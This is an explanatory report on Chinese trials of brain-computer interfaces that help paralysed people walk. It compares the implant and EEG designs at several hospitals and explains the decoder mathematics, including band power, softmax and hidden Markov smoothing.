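# Brain-computer interfaces for restoring walking in Chinese trials: algorithms, patients and evidence

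## What the trials are trying to restore

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. In May 2026 *Nature* reported that Chinese start-ups are developing AI-driven interfaces to help paralysed people walk. These systems are for people who can still intend to step but whose injured spinal cord no longer carries the command to the legs. The interface estimates the intention from brain signals and uses it to control electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, a motorised frame worn on the legs, or both.

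About 3.74 million people in China live with a spinal cord injury, and about 90,000 more are injured each year, according to *复旦大学团队用脑脊接口技术让瘫痪患者恢复行走* (陈 and 栾, 2026), a news story on a trial at Fudan University in Shanghai. The story puts the world total above 20 million. It cites no survey for these numbers, which are probably rough. If the yearly count has been steady, the Chinese figures imply that people live about forty years after the injury, which seems long. The Chinese total also covers injuries of every severity, so the number of people who cannot walk must be smaller. Very few of them have an implant. *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* (Yicai Global, December 2026) reported that around 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI of any kind for more than a month.

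### How the nervous system produces a step

Walking depends on several parts of the nervous system. According to *Walking as a Window to the Brain*, the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface, starts voluntary movement. The basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, regulate when a movement begins and how large it is, and the cerebellum refines its timing. Centres in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, then act on circuits in the cord that produce the rhythm of stepping. Throughout, the eyes, the balance organs and sensors in the muscles and joints supply information about obstacles, posture and the load on each leg.

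Most movement commands travel from the brain to the spinal cord through the corticospinal tract, which starts in the cortex, and the reticulospinal tract, which starts in the brainstem. *Impact of the brainstem in normal and impaired human movement control* (Dietz and Filli, 2026) argues that the corticospinal tract dominates skilled movements such as playing the piano, whereas ordinary stepping runs largely through the brainstem with little conscious control. Part of the evidence is that damage to the corticospinal tract in monkeys weakens the fingers and toes but impairs standing, walking and climbing only a little. The evidence in humans is indirect because researchers have few ways to test the brainstem without surgery. Stepping over an obstacle seems to need both pathways. If this account is right, electrodes over the motor cortex record from an area that does more to start and correct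 walking than to shape each ordinary step.

The spinal cord has two kinds of tissue. White matter consists of long fibres running up and down, and the grey matter inside it holds most of the nerve cell bodies. Anatomists number the cord's segments by region: cervical (C) in the neck, thoracic (T) in the chest, then lumbar (L) and sacral (S). Motor neurons in the grey matter send fibres out to the muscles. Every command to a leg muscle has to pass through these neurons.

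The motor neurons for the legs sit in a short stretch of the lower cord, and a step activates different parts of it in turn. Avaltroni, Cappellini and colleagues (2024), in *Spinal maps of motoneuron activity during human locomotion*, review maps that researchers make by recording the electrical activity of many leg muscles and assigning it to the segments that supply them. The cycle runs from one heel strike to the next heel strike of the same leg:

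- At about 10% of the cycle, activity centres on segments L2 to L4, as the muscles at the front of the thigh take the body's weight.
- At about 45%, it moves down to S1 and S2, and the calf muscles push the body forward.
- At about 60%, as the foot leaves the ground, the middle and upper lumbar segments become active again.
- At about 95%, just before the heel lands, activity spreads over all the segments.

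These maps are estimates, since nobody recorded the motor neurons directly, but they show why a stimulator must act in the right place at the right moment.

The spinal cord can generate much of this pattern itself. *A spinal network of proprioceptive reflexes* traces this idea to Charles Sherrington and Thomas Graham Brown. In 1906 Sherrington saw that cats could still make basic stepping movements after losing the use of the higher brain, and proposed that each movement triggered the next by reflex. In 1911 Graham Brown found that the rhythm continued even without sensory signals to the cord, so the cord had to contain circuits that generate it. Physiologists later named these circuits central pattern generators. How they work in humans remains unclear, but *Rare phenomena of central rhythm and pattern generation* (Minassian, Bayart and colleagues, 2023) describes one man with a complete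 thoracic injury. Electrical stimulation of his spinal cord produced muscle activity that alternated between left and right and between bending and straightening, as in walking, though this activity is far from walking itself.

### What an injury interrupts

A spinal cord injury in the neck can cause tetraplegia, which affects the arms and usually the trunk and legs as well. An injury lower down causes paraplegia, which spares the arms. In both, the initial impact tears nerve fibres and blood vessels. *Brain-spine interface* (Sivan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how swelling, poor blood supply and inflammation then enlarge the damage over hours to weeks. The core of the lesion and the scar around it hinder fibres from growing back.

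After a spinal cord injury in the neck or chest, the lumbar circuits, the motor neurons and their connections to the muscles often survive, but they no longer receive commands from the brain, and the brain no longer receives sensation from below the injury. A device that carries commands around the injury could use these surviving connections, but not every patient has them. The cord ends at about the first or second lumbar vertebra, and only nerve roots continue below it (Rupp, Biering-Sørensen and colleagues, 2021, *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury*). An injury to those roots disconnects the cord from the leg muscles and leaves the legs limp. An exoskeleton could still move such legs, but spinal stimulation would have few working nerves through which to reach the muscles.

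Even where the lower circuits survive, a command for the legs replaces only part of what was lost. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* (Gadot and Lu, 2026) points out that stimulation aimed at movement does not by itself restore feeling. Brainstem signals that adjust posture, some of them from the balance organs, also have to cross the lesion. A person may therefore be able to swing both legs at will but not stay upright without support.

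### How doctors grade an injury

The usual measure of a spinal cord injury's severity is the ASIA Impairment Scale (AIS), named after the American Spinal Injury Association (ASIA). The current rules are in the ninth edition of ASIA's *2026 International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury (ISNCSCI)*, published in July 2026. The examiner tests light touch and pinprick over the body and scores ten key muscle functions on each side. Five of these are in the leg: bending the hip (L2), straightening the knee (L3), lifting the foot (L4), lifting the toes (L5) and pointing the foot (S1). A score of 0 means total paralysis, 1 a contraction that the examiner can see or feel, 3 a full movement against gravity and 5 normal strength.

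The examiner also checks for feeling and voluntary contraction around the anus, which the lowest segments, S4–5, supply. Any signal that travels between there and the brain has crossed the lesion. ASIA's *ISNCSCI Worksheet* (2026), the form on which examiners record the results, defines five grades:

| AIS grade | What the examiner finds |
|---|---|
| A, complete | No feeling or voluntary movement at S4–5 |
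| B, sensory incomplete | Feeling at S4–5, but no voluntary anal contraction and no movement more than three segments below the motor level (the lowest level with adequate strength) on either side |
| C, motor incomplete | Voluntary anal contraction, or feeling at S4–5 together with some movement more than three segments below the motor level; fewer than half of the key muscles below the injury score 3 or more |
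| D, motor incomplete | As for C, but at least half of those muscles score 3 or more |
| E, normal | Normal results in a person who had deficits earlier |

A patient's grade can improve without any useful gain in movement. A patient who regains only some feeling at S4–5 moves from A ("complete") to B ("incomplete") with no new movement in the legs, and a patient can reach C with a flicker of muscle too weak to move a joint. The scale can also understate what a person can do. In *Classification challenges of the 2019 revised International Standards for Neurological Classification*, Kirshblum, Schmidt Read and Rupp (2021) discuss a person who can walk but is still grade A because no feeling or muscle control remains at S4–5. They cite a report that found leg function like that of grade D in 3.2% of grade A patients within the first year, and they stress that the scale does not measure function.

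ASIA's standards committee recommends examining patients with their spinal stimulators and BCIs switched off where possible, because the grade should describe the spinal cord. *International Standards for Neurological Classification of Spinal Cord Injury* (Snider, Kirshblum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grade B patient who can contract the hip muscles only during stimulation. That patient stays at grade B, but would move to grade C if the contraction persisted with the stimulator off.

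### Why "complete" rarely means severed

Grade A is assigned from a physical examination, and the patient's spinal cord is usually still in one piece. *Clinically complete spinal cord injury is not always anatomically complete* (Serratrice, 2026) reviews the scans. In one series of 55 patients, 28 were grade A on admission, but only two had a severed cord. Bleeding inside the cord was far more common than severing, with 15 cases in the grade A group. In a later group of 57 patients of mixed severity, scans showed a severed cord in 7%. These are small studies of recent injuries, and a cord that looks continuous on a scan may still conduct no signals.

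Other evidence suggests that some fibres do conduct. *Targeting Lumbar Spinal Neural Circuitry by Epidural Stimulation to Restore Motor Function* describes post-mortem studies that commonly found surviving white matter across the lesion in people whose injuries had been clinically complete. Electrical tests found traces of the brain's influence below the lesion in most such people, and researchers called their condition "discomplete". *Supraspinal and Afferent Signaling Facilitate Spinal Sensorimotor Network Excitability* cites a finding that 89% of the muscles produced electrical activity when a group of grade A and B patients tried to move their feet. The activity was too weak to count as movement, so it suggests that a connection survives but gives little indication of how useful it is.

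Gadot and Lu explain that stimulation can bring the lower circuits close enough to firing for a faint command through spared fibres to take effect. Some people with a stimulator and no brain interface have moved their legs at will. When a patient moves with both devices running, the command may therefore have come through the decoder, the spared fibres, or both.

### The parts of the systems

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull and scalp weaken and blur the signal. Electrocorticography (ECoG) gets a clearer signal from electrodes placed surgically on the brain's surface or on the dura, the tough membrane that covers the brain. Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes a Beijing implant whose electrodes are epidural, meaning they lie outside the dura without piercing it.

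A decoder is the algorithm that estimates the person's intended movement from these signals. Its output may be as simple as "step with the left leg" or may track the hip, knee and ankle separately. Many patients produce the signal by imagining a movement, such as lifting the left leg, which is called motor imagery. Latency is the delay between the intention and the resulting stimulation or movement.

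Epidural spinal stimulation delivers electrical pulses over the lower spinal cord. According to Gadot and Lu, the pulses mainly excite sensory fibres where they enter the cord, which makes the circuits for movement easier to activate. The pulses can run continuously at fixed settings or shift between electrodes to follow the phases of a step. A brain-spine interface is a BCI that controls this stimulation to move the person's own muscles.

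An exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn on the legs that moves them through a step. Its motors can supply all the force, so the wearer's muscles may do much of the work or none. A decoder can start and stop an exoskeleton without spinal cord stimulation.

### What counts as walking

News stories use "walking" for achievements that differ greatly in the support the patient needs. They form a ladder:

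1. Moving a leg in bed. The person bends a hip or straightens a knee with no weight on the leg.
2. Stepping while suspended. A harness holds the person up and carries some or all of the body's weight.
3. Stepping inside an exoskeleton. Motors guide or drive the legs, often with further support for balance.
4. Walking with a frame or crutches. The legs bear weight, and the arms help with balance and support. Some patients also wear braces to steady the joints.
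5. Walking unaided. The person balances and moves forward with no harness, motor or walking aid.

This report states where each result below falls on this ladder. A patient can move up several rungs within two weeks. 陈 and 栾 report that the first person in the Fudan trial moved both legs under brain control on the third day after surgery, stepped while suspended on the tenth, and walked just over five metres with a standing frame on the fourteenth.

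The rungs measure independence and are a poor guide to how far the nervous system has recovered. A person whose own muscles produce a weak step in a harness may have regained more control than one whom an exoskeleton carries across a room. It also matters whether the device was on, because movement under stimulation often disappears within seconds of switching it off, as Gadot and Lu note. A young man treated by a Mayo Clinic group could take steps, with body-weight support, only while his stimulator was running. Lasting recovery, meaning movement that remains with the device off, does occur. When a group in Lausanne, Switzerland, combined stimulation with intensive training in nine people, all nine regained some walking, and four could still walk without the stimulation.

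## Choosing a route from the brain to the legs

To turn an intention into a step, a team must decide where to record from the brain and what will move the legs. Chinese teams have tried several combinations:

| System | Where it records | What surgeons implant | Makers | What moves the legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, Shanghai | Inside the brain's motor area | Two thin brain electrodes, a spinal electrode and, in the planned product, one unit that records, decodes and stimulates | Fudan and its start-up Wiraxon | The patient's muscles |
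| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | On the dura | The Beinao-1 brain implant and a spinal stimulator | Chinese Institute for Brain Research and NeuCyber (Beinao-1); PINS Medical (stimulator); exoskeleton maker not reported | Muscles and motors |
| Shanghai Tongji Hospital | On the scalp | A spinal stimulator | Not reported | Muscles and motors |
| Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, Hangzhou | On the scalp | Spinal stimulating electrodes | Not reported | Motors, with stimulation to help the muscles |
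| HanBRAIN ZhiXing, Wuhan | On the scalp | Nothing | Wuhan Yiruide | Motors, plus any strength the patient has |

### Fudan: one implant and no motors

Fudan's brain-spine interface has no motors, so the muscles must produce the step. 陈 and 栾 report that surgeons insert two electrodes, each about 1 millimetre across, into the area of the brain that controls movement, and place another at the lower spine. The team wants a single small implant to record the signals, work out the intended movement and deliver the pulses. A group in Lausanne had earlier used three implants for these tasks, two at the brain and one at the spine.

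Fudan's surgeons implant the brain electrodes into the tissue. 复旦大学's *复旦AI4S突破* (2025), an article in the university's own newspaper, reports that they are placed in the motor area. In Fudan University's *Fudan’s Brain-Spine Interface Granted US FDA’s Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2025), the team's leader, Jia Fumin, describes placing electrodes directly into the target area. Haixia Dushibao's newspaper story *全球首例 截瘫患者重新走起来了* (2025) also puts them inside the brain, with the spinal electrode outside the dura. Fudan therefore records from deeper than any of the other four systems. The team calls the surgery minimally invasive, but this describes the size of the openings. The university's newspaper says that the Lausanne method left a wound the size of two palms.

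The patient has one fairly short operation, though reports of its length vary. According to the university's newspaper, the first operation covered both the brain and the spine and took about four hours instead of the planned six. Jia recalled it taking two hours instead of the planned four to five, but the two hours may cover only the placing of the electrodes.

Yu Yong, who placed the spinal electrodes, had already been implanting such devices for about four years, mainly in people with severe nerve pain. Moving the legs requires more careful placement than treating pain, because the nerve roots of the lower cord differ in length and course between people, in ways that height and build do not predict. According to 陈 and 栾, the team scans each patient's nerve roots with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and reconstructs them by computer. Surgeons use the reconstruction to choose a target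 before the operation and to position the electrode during it.

The first four patients probably did not receive the single implant. In March 2025, *脑脊接口技术* (Lu and Wang, 2025), a story in China's Science and Technology Daily, described it as a design the team had proposed, which could move the decoding from outside the body to inside. Days after the fourth operation on 3 March, the university's newspaper listed completing the skull-mounted unit and having an outside laboratory test it among the team's next steps. The team hoped the hardware would reach the clinic by the end of the year. The four operations therefore probably tested the electrodes and the method with part of the electronics outside the body. The September 2026 story by 陈 and 栾 describes the integrated implant and the same four patients together, so a reader could easily conclude that they had received it.

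### Xuanwu: three devices from three companies

Xuanwu Hospital combined existing equipment. Its brain implant, Beinao-1, is a general-purpose recorder that other hospitals use to control cursors, robotic arms and rehabilitation gloves. *“北脑一号”开启高位截瘫患者临床试验* (Hua and Sun, 2026) describes an implanted unit, a portable unit outside the body and decoding software. The two units communicate by short-range radio, so surgeons can close the scalp completely, without a wire passing through it.

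Beinao-1's electrodes do not touch brain tissue, according to Luo Minmin, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research and spoke to Hua and Sun. Luo told Fu (2026), in *聚焦前沿赛道*, that surgeons lay a flexible film with 128 recording channels on the dura and fix a coin-sized unit to the skull. The film is less than half the size of a palm. The developers call the device "semi-invasive", but Zhang and Liu (2026), in *那些用上脑机接口的人们*, a feature for the Economic Observer, count every implant that needs surgery as invasive, including those on the dura.

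The company behind Beinao-1, the institute's partner, appears under three names: NeuCyber NeuroTech (Beijing) in Xinhua, 北京芯智达神经技术有限公司 in Hua and Sun, and the romanized Beijing Xinzhida Neural Technology in the trial's public registration, Xuanwu Hospital's *BCI-Assisted SCS-EXS for Gait Optimization*. The registration lists one other industrial partner, PINS Medical, a Beijing maker of implanted stimulators, and a planned enrollment of only three participants. It does not name the maker of the exoskeleton.

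Surgeons implanted both devices in the first patient in one session in May 2025. They placed the electrodes over the brain, turned the patient over and then operated on the spine. Zhang and Liu report that the session took seven to eight hours, about twice the longer figure for Fudan. They also report that, before the surgery, the three companies' devices could not pass commands to one another because they ran different software and had different ports. The companies had to open their ports to each other, then repeatedly adjust the connections and test the settings.

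A patent from the hospital, *Integrated spinal cord electrical stimulation system, spinal cord electrical stimulation method* (Duan, Shan and colleagues, 2026), describes a main control unit that coordinates the brain recorder, the stimulator and the exoskeleton. The unit uses the brain signals to estimate which movement the patient intends and how strongly. It checks what the exoskeleton is doing and looks up the matching entry in a library of preset instructions. Each entry specifies the spinal segment to stimulate, the pulses to use, the action of the motors and two time intervals.

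The intervals determine when each device starts. If *t* is the current time, the starting times are:

- stimulation: *t* + *a* − *c*
- motors: the stimulation's starting time + *d*

Here *a* is a preset interval, *c* is a correction that depends on the strength of the intended movement, and *d* is the delay between stimulation and the start of the motors. For example, with invented values of 200 milliseconds for *a*, 50 for *c* and 100 for *d*, stimulation begins after 150 milliseconds and the motors start after 250. The delay is presumably there so that the muscles are already contracting when the frame begins to pull the leg.

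The design also allows for sensors of muscle activity, joint angle, foot pressure and trunk posture. Duan and colleagues argue that existing stimulators are hard to use at home because a professional has to set the parameters and switch modes. A system that chose its own settings would be easier to use at home once specialists had filled the library.

The hospital filed the patent in July 2025, two months after the first operation. The patent does not prove that the patient used this controller, but his description is consistent with it. He told Zhang and Liu that he imagined lifting his left leg and, when the command got through, felt a current run through the leg as the exoskeleton moved it forward. In the early sessions, he often needed many attempts to take one step.

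### Scalp recording with a spinal implant

Shanghai Tongji Hospital avoids brain surgery by recording through an EEG cap. *Shanghai Doctors Restore Mobility in Paraplegic Patient With Triple-tech Neurorehab System* (City News Service, 2026) describes a patient who had already received a spinal stimulator and regained slight muscle movement, but could not stand or walk independently. He then joined a study that added the cap and an exoskeleton. Patients who already have a stimulator may need no new implant for this route.

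At Tongji the decoded command goes to the stimulator and the exoskeleton at the same time, whereas the Xuanwu patent staggers them. The stimulation makes the leg joints bend and straighten, and the exoskeleton receives data from it in real time. City News Service says the EEG signals regulate gait rhythm and stride length. This would be hard to do with scalp recordings, and the article gives no measurements to support the claim.

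Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital uses the same three kinds of device, but seems to connect them differently. In *脊髓电刺激+脑机接口+外骨骼机器人*, Jin and Yang (2026) report that EEG signals drive the exoskeleton. They describe the stimulation as a way to awaken the damaged spinal pathways and do not say that brain signals control it. If the stimulator runs independently of those signals, the Zhejiang system is a brain-controlled exoskeleton used alongside spinal stimulation, not a brain-spine interface. In that case, an improvement in the patient's muscles could come from the stimulator even if the decoder performed badly.

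The hospital placed its electrodes at T10 to L1. Jin and Yang call these spinal cord segments, but they were more likely vertebrae, because the segments that supply the legs lie level with the lowest thoracic vertebrae and the first lumbar vertebra.

City News Service called the Tongji treatment China's first clinical use of such a combination. It is unclear which hospital was first, because the Zhejiang patient had arrived for treatment in October 2025, about six months before that article, and the article does not give the date when the Tongji patient began using the full system. By then, Xuanwu had combined an exoskeleton and a spinal stimulator with an implanted BCI.

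### Scalp recording with an exoskeleton alone

Wuhan Yiruide's HanBRAIN ZhiXing needs no surgery. The patient wears an EEG cap and imagines lifting a leg or stepping forward. An amplifier strengthens the signals and passes them to a decoder, which starts the exoskeleton when the imagined movement is clear enough. According to the company, the signal must stay above a set threshold, for example 70% (Zhang, 2026, *Wuhan-developed non-invasive BCI platform helps brain tumor patient regain walking ability*). The exoskeleton then guides the legs through a correct walking pattern.

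The system entered use at Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan in May 2026, and nearly ten patients had used it there by late June. Some had spinal cord injuries, but the patient in Zhang's article was paralysed on her left side after surgery for a brain tumour. Her recovery is weak evidence that the same training would help someone whose spinal cord no longer carries commands.

This kind of system could also suit people with damage to the nerve roots below the cord, whom spinal stimulation can hardly help.

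### What a clearer signal costs

Zhao Guoguang, the president of Xuanwu Hospital, told Zhang and Liu that recording from the scalp is like listening to music through a wall, recording from the dura is like sitting in the audience, and recording from inside the cortex is like standing beside the instruments. Surgical risk rises as the electrodes get closer to the neurons. Zhao's team chose the dura because it wanted a good signal with as little injury as possible.

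For walking, the electrodes' position matters as well as their depth. Much of the motor cortex that controls the legs lies on the inner faces of the brain's two halves, where they meet. Lim, Andersen and Nenadic (2025), in *Real-Time Brain-Computer Interface Control of Walking Exoskeleton with Bilateral Sensory Feedback*, recorded there to control an exoskeleton. They note that surgeons rarely implant electrodes in this region, but argue that doing so is safe and provides rich information about leg movement. A film over the top of the brain would be some distance from much of this area, while a thin electrode pushed into the tissue could in principle reach it. The accounts of the Fudan and Xuanwu systems do not give exact electrode positions, so it is hard to tell how much placement helps or hinders either team.

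Lim and colleagues also stimulated the sensory cortex to produce artificial feeling from both legs during walking. The accounts of the five Chinese systems describe no such feedback from the brain implant or the cap. A patient who cannot feel the floor must rely on sight, the arms or whatever sensation remains.

Electrodes placed closer to the neurons can have fewer channels. Beinao-1 has 128 channels but records through the dura. Fudan's electrodes are closer to the neurons, but the university's newspaper acknowledges that the established electrodes for human use have few channels, which limits the information available to the decoder. None of the teams has reported comparing the two arrangements in people trying to walk. Beinao-1's developers are also working on Beinao-2, an invasive implant with 512 channels. Hua and Sun report that the developers expect it to decode movement more finely.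 In mid-2026 it was still being tested in large animals.

Surgery does not guarantee a useful signal. A neurologist who had implanted a BCI in a patient paralysed on one side told Zhang and Liu that the recordings were disappointing. Dozens of paralysed people later asked for the operation, and the neurologist refused them all. Failure with a scalp system does less harm. In the same article, Zhang and Liu describe a woman paralysed on one side by a brain haemorrhage who left an EEG trial after 13 days without visible improvement. Her daughter said she would make the same choice again because the equipment could not injure her mother.

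Implants are harder to abandon, although Ma Yongjie, a neurosurgeon at Xuanwu, said that devices on the dura can stay in place for a long time and that surgeons can remove them if necessary. Xuanwu's design uses separate implants in the head and at the spine, so the spinal stimulator could keep working if the brain implant failed. Fudan's planned device would combine the electronics of both in one unit, but it would require electrodes inside the brain, and if the unit failed, the patient would lose both recording and stimulation.

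### Muscles, motors and portability

Fudan's design could become the most portable system, because an implant that decoded signals internally would need no exoskeleton or nearby computer. This advantage is limited to the electronics. Patients still needed walking aids to step under brain control during the follow-up year that 陈 and 栾 describe. Muscles weakened by years of paralysis may not carry the body's weight even when the stimulation is accurate.

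An exoskeleton supplies the strength a patient lacks and repeats the same step many times, which is useful in training, but it is another machine to fit, charge and supervise. HanBRAIN ZhiXing adds an EEG cap with wet electrodes, which need gel or fluid to make contact with the scalp. The company says it has overcome the inefficiency that long kept such caps out of clinical use, but the system is still better suited to hospitals than to outdoor use. Xuanwu used the exoskeleton for training. Xinhua reports that five months after surgery the first patient began to move both thighs independently and to walk with braces and crutches.

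The choice between muscles and motors also determines how much information the decoder has to supply. An exoskeleton with a programmed gait needs little more than a reliable start signal, because the path of each joint is already programmed into the motors. Fudan's system has no programmed frame to correct a mistake. Jia told the university's newspaper that a patient could fall if the algorithm missed an attempt to lift the leg, or recognised it a few seconds late.

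## Decoding the intention to step

A decoder for walking can miss or delay an intended step, or trigger an unintended one. Settings that reduce one kind of error usually increase the other.

The published decoders for walking follow broadly the same sequence. They record the brain's electrical activity, filter it and measure its power in several frequency bands over a short time window. They use these measurements to estimate whether the person is resting or trying to step and, in some systems, with which leg. They then smooth the estimates over successive windows and send a command to the stimulator or the exoskeleton.

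### From voltages to features

*Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023) describes the Lausanne system that Fudan's team used for comparison. The system's recorder sampled the voltage at each electrode 586 times a second. A filter kept the frequencies between 1 and 300 hertz (cycles per second), removing slow drifts and fast electrical noise that carry little information about movement.

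Researchers divide the remaining frequencies into bands, with boundaries that vary a little between groups: theta (4 to 8 hertz), alpha (8 to 12), beta (12 to 30) and gamma (above 30). When a person moves or tries to move, power over the motor cortex usually falls in the lower bands and rises in the gamma band. Wang, McCrimmon and colleagues (2021) report in *Decoding of the Walking States and Step Rates from Cortical Electrocorticogram Signals* that gamma power over the leg area rises when walking starts, bursts at each stride and falls when walking stops. This makes gamma activity especially useful for timing, but scalp electrodes mostly miss it. In *Decoding lower-limb movement attempts from electro-encephalographic signals in spinal cord injury patients*, Toni, De Seta and colleagues (2026) studied EEG from four people with spinal cord injuries. They found reliable differences between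 rest and attempted movement in the lower bands but very rarely in gamma.

The decoder measures the power in each band over a window. For *n* samples of the filtered voltage, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the power is the mean of their squares:

*P* = (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*ₙ²) / *n*

A long window averages out more noise but contains more old data, so just after the person decides to step, most of the window still reflects rest. Wang and colleagues used windows of 750 milliseconds. The Lausanne group used windows of 200 to 500 milliseconds and moved them forward 100 milliseconds at a time, which gave ten estimates a second.

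Each measurement of this kind is a feature. The Lausanne decoder used 64 electrodes, 24 frequencies and two to five time points, giving 3,072 to 7,680 features per window. A decoder with fewer electrodes has fewer features, so one noisy electrode does more harm.

### Scoring each window

A linear decoder multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. For each possible state *k* (here rest, left step or right step), the score is

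*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁*x*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖₙ*x*ₙ + *b*ₖ

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the features, the *w* terms are the weights and *b*ₖ is a constant. The right side of the brain controls the left leg, so gamma power over the right leg area would have a positive weight in the score for a left step. Beta power at the same place, which falls during an attempt, would have a negative weight.

A second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

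*q*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

For example, scores of 1.0 for rest, 2.1 for left and 1.0 for right give probabilities of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A linear formula without the softmax step can also estimate a quantity, such as how far the person wants to bend the hip.

Researchers tell the person when to rest and when to attempt each movement, and they use those instructions to label the training data. The algorithm then finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. Wang and colleagues worked with people who could walk, so they could check the labels against motion sensors on the leg. When the leg is paralysed, researchers have to rely on the instructions alone. If the person's attention lapses during training, the algorithm learns from a wrong label, and if it lapses during a later test, a correct output is counted as an error.

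### Smoothing over several windows

A decoder that acted on every window separately would produce many false steps. At ten windows a second, a decoder that misclassifies 1% of windows makes about six errors a minute, any of which could move a leg while the person is standing still.

One remedy is a hidden Markov model. It treats the person's intention as a state that nobody can observe directly and that seldom changes from one window to the next. The model combines two things: what the current window suggests, and how likely each state was a moment ago. If *p*ᵢ(*t* − 1) is the probability of state *i* after the previous window and *T*ᵢₖ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *k*, the prediction before the new data arrive is

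*r*ₖ(*t*) = *p*₁(*t* − 1)*T*₁ₖ + *p*₂(*t* − 1)*T*₂ₖ + *p*₃(*t* − 1)*T*₃ₖ

The model then multiplies each prediction by the evidence from the new window and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*ₖ(*t*) = *L*ₖ(*t*)*r*ₖ(*t*) / [*L*₁(*t*)*r*₁(*t*) + *L*₂(*t*)*r*₂(*t*) + *L*₃(*t*)*r*₃(*t*)]

Here *L*ₖ is the likelihood, which measures how well the features fit state *k*. The Lausanne decoder uses the softmax probabilities instead, which are interchangeable with the likelihoods if every state appears equally often in the training data.

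Suppose that the person is certainly at rest and then begins trying to lift the left leg. The probability of staying in a state is 0.9, and the probability of moving to each of the other two is 0.05. Every new window has likelihoods of 0.2 for rest, 0.6 for left and 0.2 for right. In the first window, the calculation is:

- rest: 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18
- left: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03
- right: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

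The total is 0.22, so the probability of "left" is 0.03 / 0.22, or about 0.14. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Window | Rest | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

If the system issues a command when a probability passes 0.5, the left leg moves after the third window, instead of after the first as it would without smoothing. Smoothing helps when the first window was only noise. If the second window instead favours rest, with likelihoods of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability of "left" falls from 0.14 to 0.07 and the leg does not move.

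This adds a delay of two windows, which is 0.2 seconds if a new window arrives every 100 milliseconds, but 1.5 seconds if the windows last 750 milliseconds and do not overlap. A higher staying probability lengthens the delay. At 0.99, "left" would not pass 0.5 until the fifth window. When windows overlap, the probabilities can also rise faster than the evidence justifies, because the formula treats each window as fresh evidence although it shares most of its data with the one before.

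Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy. Their decoder averages the probability of walking over up to three recent windows and compares the result with two thresholds. Walking starts when the average rises above the higher threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. The system stays in its current state while the average is between the two, so a probability that hovers around one value does not make the legs start and stop repeatedly.

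### The Lausanne decoder

The participant in Lausanne was a 38-year-old man with an incomplete spinal cord injury in the neck. He had used a spinal stimulator for about three years, so the new operation added only the brain implants. Surgeons replaced two 5-centimetre-wide circles of skull with titanium recorders, each holding 64 electrodes against the dura. The system used only 32 electrodes on each side because the radio link could not carry more data at the required rate.

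A headset powered the recorders through the skin and received their signals. A portable computer did all the decoding outside the body and sent new settings to a pulse generator in the abdomen, a model that doctors commonly use for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. For home use, the group built the equipment into a walking frame, and the participant could set it up by himself in less than five minutes.

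Lorach and colleagues decided where to put the recorders by measuring the magnetic fields of the man's brain while he attempted to move. The electrodes nearest the midline later proved most informative about the legs, as expected from the anatomy of the leg area. Electrodes further out responded to the arms.

The group originally developed the algorithm for arm movements. Its full name is the recursive exponentially weighted Markov-switching multilinear model. "Recursive exponentially weighted" means that the algorithm keeps updating its weights and gives older data less influence. "Markov-switching" refers to a hidden Markov model, called the gate, which estimates which joint the person is trying to move. "Multilinear" refers to a set of linear formulas, called experts, each of which estimates the size and direction of one movement.

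The output for joint *k* is

*U*ₖ = *φ*ₖ × *p*ₖ × the product of (1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the other states

where *φ*ₖ is the expert's estimate and *p*ₖ is the probability from the gate. The formula weakens the stimulation when the intention is unclear. In a case with three states, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 multiply the first expert's estimate by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the factor drops to 0.27.

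For walking, the group removed the experts and kept only the gate, since a person does not step with both legs at the same time. The gate assigned probabilities to idling, bending the left hip and bending the right hip, and the highest probability set the strength of the stimulation. The participant could therefore vary the stimulation through the clarity of his brain signal, but the system did not estimate how high he wanted to lift his foot.

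Calibration was quick. The participant attempted movements on cue while the algorithm updated its weights every 15 seconds and estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often the cues changed from one state to another. At first the system added the correct answer to the decoder's output, and it withdrew this help as the model improved. A walking model typically needed 30 repetitions of each leg movement and three minutes of rest. During the rest, the participant talked and moved his hands and trunk, so that the decoder learned to ignore the brain activity that accompanies ordinary standing, when false steps would be most dangerous.

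Lying down, he could control his hip muscles with 97% accuracy after less than two minutes of calibration. With seven states (the hip, knee and ankle on each side, plus rest), accuracy was 74%, against 14% for guessing. The latency was 1.1 seconds. The accuracy figures do not count this delay as an error, because the group aligned the decoded signal with the cues before comparing them.

For walking, the group reported a different measure, because nobody cued the man's steps and there was no record of his intentions to compare with the output. The measure was the peak probability of a right step at each step, which averaged 0.92 in the first session and 0.97 eleven months later. It describes how decisive the model's output was. More direct evidence is that he could start, stop and stand still at will, and that the decoder triggered no false steps while he paused. He was walking with crutches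 and with the stimulation on, which is the fourth rung of the ladder. When the group switched the interface off during that test, his steps stopped at once, although the decoder still detected his attempts.

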